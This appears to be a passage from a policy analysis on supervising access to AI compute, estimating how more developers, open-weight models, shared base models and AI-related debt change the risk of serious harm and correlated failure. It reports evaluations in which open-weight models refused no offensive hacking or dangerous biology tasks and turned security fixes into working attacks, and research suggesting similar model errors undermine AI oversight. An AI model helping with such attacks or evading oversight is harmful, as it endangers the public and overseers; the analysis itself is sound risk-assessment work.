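Suppose a bank lends $1 million, expects to earn $30,000 on the loan and would lose $500,000 if the borrower defaulted. The loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below about 6%, so the bank has a reason to investigate the borrower. Now suppose a cloud company makes a $300,000 profit from renting chips to a developer that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage to other people. The expected damage of $500,000 exceeds the profit, but the company still gains from the deal unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the damage. Its own interest is in whether the customer will pay, and a well-funded criminal may pay reliably.

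Providers have some reasons to care what their customers do. A scandal can drive away other customers, and a model provider whose model helps with an attack will probably be named in the news. This pressure is weaker for a small cloud company that few people have heard of, particularly if investigators can't tell whose chips the attacker used.

The difference in incentives also changes what growth could predict. A bank's bad loans eventually reduce its profits, and the studies measure that damage. But a provider's harmful customers may never reduce its profits, so even if growth leads to careless approvals, the losses may appear only in the accounts of others, such as a hospital or a bank.

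### The case against the inference

Access may grow without any drop in standards. A price cut like OpenAI's in July 2026 lets small firms afford products that had been too expensive, even if the company checks every applicant as carefully as before. Credit booms can have harmless causes too, and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that booms often accompany financial reform and economic growth. Better technology can also improve the checks, for example by spotting fraudulent accounts that a tired employee would miss.

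Growth rates that would stand out in banking are ordinary in AI. Even at the height of the bank mergers of the late 1990s, the typical bank in the fastest-growing quarter of banks expanded its lending by about 40% a year. Anthropic's number of large customers rose more than twelvefold in a year. A threshold based on bank growth rates would therefore flag almost every successful provider, however careful it was. A supervisor could instead rank providers against one another, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues ranked banks. But they had about 200 banks to rank in a typical year, whereas only a few companies provide most access to compute.

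The most serious gap is that nobody has a list of access providers whose customers caused serious harm, together with the providers' earlier growth rates. The banking results, by contrast, rest on thousands of failures, each with a date and accounts from the years before. A similar list for access providers would not build up by itself. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) point out in *Supervising Failing Banks* that even the figures that reveal a failing bank are partly a product of supervision, because officials make troubled banks admit their losses. Until someone requires access providers to report incidents, a provider may have none on record because it has not looked for them.

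The evidence from banking gives a supervisor reason to investigate fast growth, but it is too limited to treat a particular growth rate as dangerous. A supervisor would learn more by asking whether a provider's checks are keeping up with its growth.

### Indicators to watch

A supervisor could collect the figures below from each provider every quarter. A worrying change in any of them may have an innocent explanation, so the supervisor should investigate before imposing any restriction.

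| Change | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More customers added per reviewer | Reviewers have less time for each application | Software has taken over routine checks |
| Higher share of applications approved | The provider has relaxed its standards | Clearer rules discourage unsuitable applicants |
| More incidents per new customer | The provider is accepting riskier customers | The provider has become better at detecting misuse |
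| More new customers whom another provider refused | Rejected developers are moving to the least careful provider | The other provider refused them over credit or a lack of chips |
| Larger debt payments relative to revenue | The provider needs to fill its chips quickly | A new data centre has just opened and customers are still arriving |

If a provider adds 2,000 customers one year with 20 reviewers and 10,000 the next with 25, the number of successful applications per reviewer rises from 100 to 400. The supervisor should then ask which checks the provider dropped or automated, and test whether the new process still catches customers the old one would have refused.

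Incidents per new customer can be a badly misleading measure during rapid growth, for the same reason that new banks look healthy. Suppose a provider adds 1,000 customers in one year and 4,000 in the next, and 2% of each group cause an incident exactly a year after joining. In the second year the supervisor would see 20 incidents and 4,000 new customers, an apparent rate of 0.5%, which is a quarter of the true rate. The supervisor could avoid this error by using the start dates in the register to count incidents separately for each year's group of customers over, say, their first two years.

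The drawback is that the supervisor has to wait two years. To find out sooner, it could draw a random sample of approved applications and ask experienced reviewers to repeat the checks, using only what the provider knew at the time. If they would have refused 3% of the customers approved two years ago but 9% of those approved last month, the provider has probably lowered its standards, even if none of the new customers has caused an incident yet.

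## Estimating how more developers change the chance of serious harm

Having more developers could raise the risk of serious harm even if no provider lowers its standards, because each new developer might have an accident or misuse its access. The size of the increase depends on how likely a single developer is to cause serious harm alone, for example by releasing a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals. Failures with a shared cause, such as a flaw in a model that many developers use, need a separate calculation.

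### The chance of at least one incident

Suppose each of n developers has a probability p of causing serious harm in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one incident a year is 9.5% for 100 developers, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. This chance is a poor guide as it nears 100%, because going from 5,000 developers to 10,000 barely changes it but doubles the expected number of incidents, n × p, from five a year to ten. The formula also doesn't account for how bad each incident is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of attacks a year by their chance of success and by the expected harm from each success.

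*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last if many people had the means to end it. An incident becomes as likely as not after roughly 0.7/(n × p) years, which is seven years for 100 developers with a p of 0.1%. If the number of developers doubles every year, this takes only three years, because 100, 200 and 400 developers in successive years add up to the same 700 developer-years of risk.

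Nobody knows p for AI developers, and 0.1% is only an illustration. If p were 0.3%, 1,000 developers would have about a 5% chance of a year without an incident. So after one such year, a supervisor can be fairly confident that p is below 0.3%, but has little reason to think it is as low as 0.1%.

*Safety Cases* (2024) considers the formula as applied to AI systems acting on their own and calls it naive, partly because people react to failed attempts. If somebody notices and reports one developer's near miss, and providers tighten their checks in response, p falls for every other developer. The formula would then overstate the risk over several years.

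### When developers differ

Real developers do not all have the same p. For example, 900 out of 1,000 might buy API access and each have a yearly risk of 0.01%, another 90 might rent chips and each have a risk of 0.1%, and the last ten might be reckless or malicious and each have a risk of 8%. The average is still about 0.1%, and the chance of at least one incident is 64%, almost the same as before. But the ten high-risk developers account for most of that chance, so the effect of a change depends heavily on whether it affects them.

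| Change to the example | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 64% |
| Safeguards halve the risk from the 900 API customers | 62% |
| The number of ordinary API customers doubles | 67% |
| The number of developers of every kind doubles | 87% |
| Checks exclude five of the ten high-risk developers | 45% |
| Checks exclude all ten | 16% |
| Safeguards cut every developer's risk by 90% | 9% |

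Adding 900 ordinary customers raises the chance of serious harm by three percentage points, while removing ten dangerous ones lowers it by 48. The total number of developers is therefore a weak indicator of risk unless the supervisor also knows who the newcomers are. Growth is much more worrying if high-risk developers make up the same share of newcomers as of existing customers, or a larger share because other providers have turned them away.

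The result in the last row of the table is hard to achieve because safeguards cover only some kinds of access. A model provider can monitor API requests, block some and close accounts. If all ten high-risk developers used an API and its safeguards stopped 90% of the harm they would otherwise cause, the overall chance of serious harm would fall to 23%. If five of the ten then switched to running open-weight models on their own or rented chips, where those safeguards don't apply, the chance would rise to 47%.

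Estimates for biological attacks also depend on who gains access. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and technology to create one. A more detailed model in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) gives a weaker relationship. In its scenario, future AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. This is mainly because Righetti assumes the newly capable people, most of whom are not biologists, are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

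These numbers rest largely on judgement. The higher figure assumes that nobody introduces new safeguards, and its 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Whether many weak actors pose more danger than a few strong ones also depends on how hard the harmful act is. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treat a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. If a well-resourced actor has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps and a weak one has a 50% chance, the strong actor succeeds 35% of the time and the weak one 0.1%, so one strong actor is a bigger threat than 100 weak ones. With three steps, the figures are 73% and 12.5%, and the 100 weak actors are by far the bigger threat. A supervisor therefore has more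 reason to care about the number of small developers if an AI model removes steps or makes them easy.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Careful and well-meaning developers can also cause harm by misjudging a decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the action affects everyone. Suppose several developers, each with a model that could speed up vaccine research but could also help someone make a weapon, must each decide whether to publish the weights. Each publishes if it estimates that the overall value of doing so is positive. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the most optimistic developer decides the outcome, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

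The calculation is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful action for a good one. In one example, the true value of publishing is −1 and developers' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication beneficial. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50% with four developers and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released them but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

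One remedy is for each developer to ask why nobody else has acted. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, a developer who knows that three others face the same choice should publish only if its estimate is above 1 rather than above zero. Developers could also share their evidence or leave the decision to the group. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggests deferring to existing laws and customs when they prevent one member from acting alone.

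Critics think the unilateralist's curse is a weaker argument for restraint than it seems. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it mostly affects people who ignore their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without general consent and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity.

The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If five agencies could each veto a project with a true value of +1, and made errors of the same size, there would be a 58% chance that at least one wrongly stopped it. A supervisor who wants to prevent reckless releases should therefore avoid giving every reviewer a separate veto.

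### Cheaper compute widens access and raises the frontier

The number of developers capable of causing a given harm can grow without any new customers, because the same money buys a better model each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides this improvement into two parts. Better chips turn a budget of i dollars into more operations, f_h(i), and better algorithms turn those operations into higher performance, f_a(f_h(i)). The cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on one image-recognition test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

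When performance gets cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of it (the access effect), and each developer, including those already ahead, gets higher performance for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues take this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data.

If a large laboratory, a medium-sized firm and a hobbyist each keep their budgets constant as efficiency improves, the laboratory will be the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. The firm can do so later, and eventually so can the hobbyist, but by then the laboratory has moved on to abilities that neither can reach. Leaders may get further ahead if they raise their budgets faster than others or keep their best algorithms secret. Their lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, as it has for recognising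 handwritten digits.

The access effect can be very large. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a forecast that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability will fall roughly a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in five years, which a small company could afford.

The two effects need different kinds of attention from a supervisor. Close oversight of the few leading laboratories gives early warning, because most new dangers will first appear there, but it cannot contain an ability that thousands of other developers will later be able to afford. Pilz and colleagues therefore stress the interval between an ability's discovery and its wide availability, when the leaders can warn governments and use their better models to build defences.

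### What a new customer adds when open-weight models exist

Smaller developers that cannot afford to train a model can buy API access immediately or download an open-weight model soon afterwards. API access therefore adds risk only to the extent that it lets them do harm that they could not have done with an open-weight model. If each of 1,000 developers has a 0.1% yearly risk of causing an incident with a leading closed model and a 0.08% risk with the best open-weight alternative, the chance of at least one incident in a year is 63% with API access and 55% without it. Selling them access adds eight percentage points to that chance.

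How good the alternative is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag behind the best existing models may be longer, since laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they had not released.

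The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months. In July the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some open-weight models may have been trained on the public questions.

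Refusing an API customer could increase the risk if the customer switches to an open-weight model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. When open-weight models already have the abilities a customer would use, the customer may be less dangerous on a monitored API.

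Refusing to rent out chips may not stop a developer who has downloaded a model, because using it can take very little compute. AISI tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks and estimated that a long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

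Access to the best closed models still matters for the newest abilities, although Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that open-weight progress has made the debate over who should have access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model irrelevant. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is useful only if they act quickly. Epoch AI reports that the newer GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

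### A laboratory trial with novices

The calculations above assume that access to AI makes a newcomer more dangerous, which is hard to measure. The best experimental evidence in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

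The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on some other measures. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, although this difference could be due to chance. AI users also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible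 range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial found no sign of the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario, but the margin of error is just wide enough to include it.

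The trial is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Participants relied mostly on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. By Raschka's measure, anyone can now download a model that matches the closed frontier of September 2026, more than a year after the trial began. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since people are getting better at using AI and newer biology tools make fewer errors with sequences and materials. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and either step could stop a real attacker. The trial therefore supports a low estimate of what AI added for novices in mid-2025, but a supervisor would need to repeat it with current models before relying on that estimate.

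### The case for broad access

These calculations include the harm that new developers might do but not the harm they might prevent. The at-least-one formula also applies to discoveries. If each of 1,000 developers has a 0.1% chance of finding a critical flaw in widely used software before an attacker does, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. One such discovery can protect every user of the software once a fix is released, whereas an attacker may have to break into each victim's system separately. Halving the number of developers would reduce the number of possible attackers, but it would also cut the chance of such a discovery to 39%.

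Safety research also needs access. Some of the work AISI's staff do requires a model's weights, and outside researchers cannot inspect a closed model in the same way. Users benefit from open-weight models because they can run them privately and no supplier can change them or take them away. Competition would suffer if only a few companies could offer advanced AI. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes very large price reductions once an open model can do a given task.

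The most serious objection to restricting access is that it could concentrate power. Kembery warns that excessive regulation could entrench some people's values and interests over others'. If a few companies and governments control the most capable systems, everyone else depends on their honesty and competence and may lack the tools to detect abuse. Sandberg and Nelson's model supports this worry, since it finds that a difficult attack with many steps is most likely to come from a powerful actor. Reducing the number of small developers may therefore lower one risk while raising another that the formula does not measure.

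These arguments are strongest where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and spread the benefit quickly, as with software fixes. They are weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Giving defenders the newest models first, with a waiting period before wider release, would keep many of the benefits of broad access.

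Access can be broad without including everyone. In the example of 1,000 developers, excluding the ten most dangerous would cut the chance of an incident from 64% to 16% and leave the other 990 free to work. But those ten are hard to identify. A check that caught them all but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would also exclude about 50 honest developers.

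## Finding out whether developers would fail together

Excluding dangerous developers does nothing about a fault that the remaining ones share. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, meaning that their products stop working or start doing harm. If the failures are independent, about ten developers fail in an average year, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 0.2%. Now suppose that all 1,000 depend on one provider, which has a 1% chance of failing, and that they fail only when it does. The average is still ten a year, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together, a systemic risk that the average doesn't show.

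Most real cases fall in between. Let c be the correlation between any two developers' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For n developers who each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the number of failures in a typical year is from the average. In the example, it is about 3 developers when c is 0, 32 when c is 0.1, and 100 when c is 1. Even a weak correlation can therefore greatly increase the variation when there are many developers.

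Nobody can estimate c for AI developers from past failures, because no proper record of those failures exists. A supervisor has to start instead by finding out what developers have in common.

### Clouds, models and software in common

A shared cloud is the simplest link between developers. If the cloud company's network breaks, all the developers who rent compute there lose it at once and notice within minutes. Many more may depend on the same cloud without realising it. For example, a firm that sells a medical chatbot might buy API access from a model provider that rents chips from a cloud company the firm has never dealt with. If five model providers all rented from that cloud, a customer who split its orders among them would have no protection against the cloud's outages.

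A flaw in a shared base model can take much longer to notice than an outage, because the products keep running and give wrong answers. How the flaw is repaired depends on how developers access the model. A provider can correct an API model for every customer on the same day, but a bad update can harm them all just as quickly. Developers who run an open-weight model don't receive unwanted updates, but each must install corrections itself, and some never will.

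Developers also build on the same open-source software. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) states that by late May, Anthropic had used its Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in such software, and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. An attacker who finds a flaw first can use the same method against everyone who runs the program. Fixes also carry a shared risk, since the Bank expects hurried and poorly tested ones to cause outages.

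The Bank describes three ways AI-assisted hacking could affect finance. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers and the main burden is constant repair work. In the middle case, large firms defend themselves well, but disruption still reaches them through smaller suppliers that many of them share. In the worst case, attackers exploit similar weaknesses at several firms at once, and suppliers can't help all their clients at the same time. AI developers are equally exposed to this shortage of help. A small firm's support contract may work well for an isolated problem but be nearly useless if a thousand other customers need help at the same time.

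### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft's email service Exchange Online and the services that depend on it were down worldwide for 23 hours and 50 minutes on 12 and 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), users in more than 70 countries reported problems, British hospitals cancelled some operations, and one consultancy put the losses at about $7 billion.

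The defect that caused the outage had been present for months in Microsoft's gateway servers, which direct network traffic. Microsoft introduced it in July while fixing something else, and it did no harm under normal loads. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) explains that Microsoft then moved traffic from Teams, its meetings service, onto the same gateway when about 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of use for an unrelated reason. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

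In a simplified example of such a cascade, 100 servers each handle 70 units of traffic and fail above 80. If 14 drop out, the remaining 86 must handle about 81 units each, so they begin to fail too. An engineer who inspected the servers one by one beforehand would have found nothing wrong, because each had spare capacity.

The outage affected AI companies only partly. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was disrupted, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported problems with the connectors between their products and Microsoft's applications (Barik, *Microsoft global outage*). Neither report describes the companies' own models going down. The outage is therefore good evidence of how a hidden fault at one supplier can reach thousands of organisations, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a cloud provider stopped supplying AI chips.

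Other systems failed in the same week. American airlines and other carriers cancelled 12,462 flights on 13 November after a fault in the air traffic control network, and the software company Workday and some banks also had trouble. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials had no evidence that the failures were connected. A supervisor has to trace the cause first, because counting these as one correlated failure just because they happened together would overestimate c.

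### Why developers choose the same model

Sharing a supplier can make sense for each developer but leave them worse off as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. The firm that chooses second can't have the person the first has taken. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that its competitor can also use.

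Even so, the people hired can be worse on average when both firms use the algorithm. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms pass her over, whereas two independent evaluators would give her two chances. Each firm may still do better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so neither has a reason to stop using it. This can happen without an outage or any other shock, but only if the algorithm's advantage is fairly small, because a much more accurate algorithm would improve hiring even if everyone used it.

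The same trade-off applies to reliability. Suppose 1,000 developers use a variety of base models, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing in a year. If they all switch to a single better model, with a 1% chance each year of a flaw that makes them all fail, the average number of failures falls from 20 a year to ten, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 fail together.

Whether the switch was a mistake depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If 1,000 simultaneous failures do exactly 1,000 times as much harm as one, the developers were right to switch. If they do far more, because customers have no working product to turn to and repair teams are overwhelmed, the old arrangement may have been safer. Harm is probably close to proportional for a product that writes advertising copy, but not for one that helps hospitals check prescriptions.

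### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models protects developers only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving two models the same test. Suppose each gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten questions, so an overlap of 50 would show that they share weaknesses. Researchers can also check how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

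In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

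These figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. If the answer key to a question is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for the same correct answer, and the best models will appear the most alike. Test questions also differ greatly from real use, where developers add their own instructions, data and checks. The tests predate the models of late 2026, so a supervisor would want to repeat them with the most common models in the register.

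Adapting a shared model may not reduce the errors that developers have in common. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common components fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably increased these common failures. Sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Knowing that two firms build on the same model is therefore not enough to determine how exposed they are to the same flaw.

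### Two models of AI and financial stability

Economists have begun to model correlated AI failure mathematically. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) consider a "fleet" of AI agents (systems that act rather than only predict) all built on the same base model. They calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far its effects reach, much as banks calculate expected loan losses.

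Nagaraj and Lee's main result concerns expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. In the example of 1,000 independent developers, an average of about 1.9% fail in the worst 1% of years. With 10,000 independent developers, the figure falls to about 1.3% because good and bad luck cancel out. If all of them share one provider with a 1% chance of failing, the figure is 100% whether there are 1,000 or 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that a shared model sets a minimum worst-case loss, which enlarging the fleet doesn't lower.

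They also model contagion, in which one agent's failure causes others. In the simplest such models, the total depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If that number is 0.8, one initial failure leads to about five in total, and at 0.95 it leads to about 20. At 1 or above, failures can spread through much of the fleet. Separating agents helps limit this spread, but it doesn't remove a flaw they all share. A shared model also attracts attackers, who can reach more victims for the same effort as the fleet grows.

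Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, don't estimate how large these effects are. They describe their numbers as illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem. Their strongest conclusion, that only measures taken in advance can prevent irreversible harm and monitoring can't, assumes that reviewers can't intercept the harmful action. That assumption is plausible for a leaked file but wrong for a payment that a bank holds for an hour before sending. Their result about shared models is more robust because it requires only a flaw that affects every agent at once.

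Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, do estimate some of their numbers, though for investors rather than AI developers. In their model, investors who use AI receive signals that contain a common error, so they tend to misjudge an asset in the same direction. Their trades move its price, and the AI systems then retrain on data that includes those price movements. The strength of the effect is

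r = φρβ / λ′

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is the correlation of their signals, β is the strength of the feedback from predictions to the market, and λ′ is the effect of trading on prices. The model multiplies losses in extreme events by 1/(1 − r). If r is 0.1, losses are 11% larger, and if r is 0.4, they are 67% larger, so the danger grows faster than r itself. If there is no feedback, r is zero. Investors who make the same mistakes then make prices more volatile, but the losses don't feed on themselves.

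Meng and Chen used the quarterly holdings that 10,957 large investment managers reported to American regulators between 2013 and 2024. They estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and conclude that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. The three estimates multiply to only 0.12, so the range for r also depends on λ′ being between 0.34 and 0.78.

The weakest estimates are φ and β. The data show what managers held but not whether AI chose it, so Meng and Chen infer adoption from holdings becoming more alike, which could have other causes. They estimate β from how long prices stay away from an asset's underlying value, and acknowledge that proving causation would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions. One finding favours their explanation. Differences in returns among managers classed as AI users were about the same in calm and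 stressed markets (a ratio of 1.08), while differences among the others grew by 41%. If borrowing were the cause, the AI users' returns should also have spread out under stress as some sold faster than others. But this is a weak test because the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

Together, the two papers suggest that a supervisor should ask whether new developers share a model and whether their mistakes alter the data that later decisions depend on. Neither paper predicts what happens when more developers gain access to compute.

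### From a developer's default to a lender's loss

Developers can also fail together for financial reasons. A developer rents chips from a cloud company, which bought them with money from a lender that can take them if the cloud company defaults. For example, a small cloud company might have borrowed $800 million from a private credit fund, which lends outside the banking system.

| | Assets | Debts | Own capital |
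|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $1,000 million of chips, $20 million of cash | $800 million | $220 million |
| Lender | $800 million loan to the cloud company, $4,200 million of other loans | $4,500 million | $500 million |

The cloud company earns $300 million a year, including $180 million from one developer. It spends $80 million on power and staff and $80 million on interest, which leaves $140 million. If the developer goes bankrupt, revenue falls to $120 million while costs stay at $160 million, and the company's $20 million of cash runs out in six months. CoreWeave got 45% of its revenue from one customer in early 2026, which suggests that the example is plausible.

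The outcome then depends on whether other developers are failing too. If chips are scarce, the cloud company rents out the idle ones again within weeks and the lender is unaffected. If the cloud company can't find a new customer and the lender has to seize the chips and sell them for 75% of their purchase price, the lender recovers $750 million and loses $50 million, a tenth of its capital. But if many developers are failing at the same time, few people want chips. If the chips sell for 40% of their purchase price, the lender loses $400 million, or four-fifths of its capital. If a second loan like this one failed in the same way, it would wipe out the lender and leave the lender's own creditors, which may include banks, with a loss of $300 million.

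The collateral is therefore least reliable when the lender most needs it. A lender that judged each loan separately might assume a resale price of 75% for every loan, because chips fetch that much when only one borrower fails.

Financial trouble can also cause technical failures. If a bankrupt developer's unpaid bills force its cloud company to shut down, the company's other customers lose their compute even though they paid their own bills. A supervisor that records only technical links would see no connection between those customers and the bankrupt developer.

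### Borrowing, cross-investment and concentration

Large technology companies paid for most AI infrastructure from their profits until recently, but the Bank of England's July report describes a rapid shift towards borrowing. The five largest builders of AI data centres, often called hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), accounted for 3% of outstanding high-quality US corporate debt at the end of 2025 but more than 15% of new issues by early May 2026. AI companies also accounted for 41% of new borrowing, excluding refinancing, in the riskier high-yield market. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going into AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

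Much of this debt lasts longer than ten years. Most of it has paid for buildings rather than chips, but even a building can become outdated if it can't power or cool the latest chips. The Bank cites a JP Morgan estimate that chips alone may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. How quickly chips lose value is disputed, since shortages keep old chips in use while better chips make the old ones less attractive. If a lender makes a ten-year loan against a chip that is obsolete after five years, it has no collateral for half the term.

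Some of the demand for chips comes from companies in which the sellers have invested. If a chip maker puts $1 billion into a developer and the developer spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $1 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that this circular financing makes it hard to judge real demand. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer. Such investments can still be sound, and the chip maker has good reason to help a valuable customer through a bad year.

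Promises to pay are larger still. The European Central Bank counted $4.5 trillion of commitments that eight American technology companies had made but did not yet show as debts, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. They include future payments for data centres, cloud services and chips. The total shows that many companies are counting on each other, since one company's promised payment may be another's expected revenue. It isn't a forecast of losses, because the companies will receive something for their money. Cloud companies can also borrow against a developer's long-term contract, such as OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle. The lender's security then depends partly on the developer's ability to pay.

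In August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, raised these links with G20 governments and warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports that Bailey was less concerned about the growth of borrowing by investors than about its combination with high share prices, concentrated markets and, in particular, growing cross-investment between AI companies and large technology firms. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money loses 40% of their own stake when the price falls by 20%. The lender may then demand cash, which forces the investor to sell shares and pushes prices down further.

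Bailey also asked financial firms to make sure that they could recover from cyberattacks and that their critical technology suppliers were resilient, according to the FSB (2026). He is governor of the Bank of England as well, so the letter and the Bank's reports are not independent opinions.

The Bank's staff modelled a severe fall in AI share prices that pulled the US stock market down by 45% over six quarters and raised companies' borrowing costs relative to governments' by 3.5 percentage points. They estimated that British output would fall by 2.2 percentage points, mostly because finance would become more expensive. The Bank judged that British banks had already withstood shocks of this size in its earlier stress tests. It also thought the small stock of AI debt at the start of 2026 had limited the danger, though that protection was disappearing quickly.

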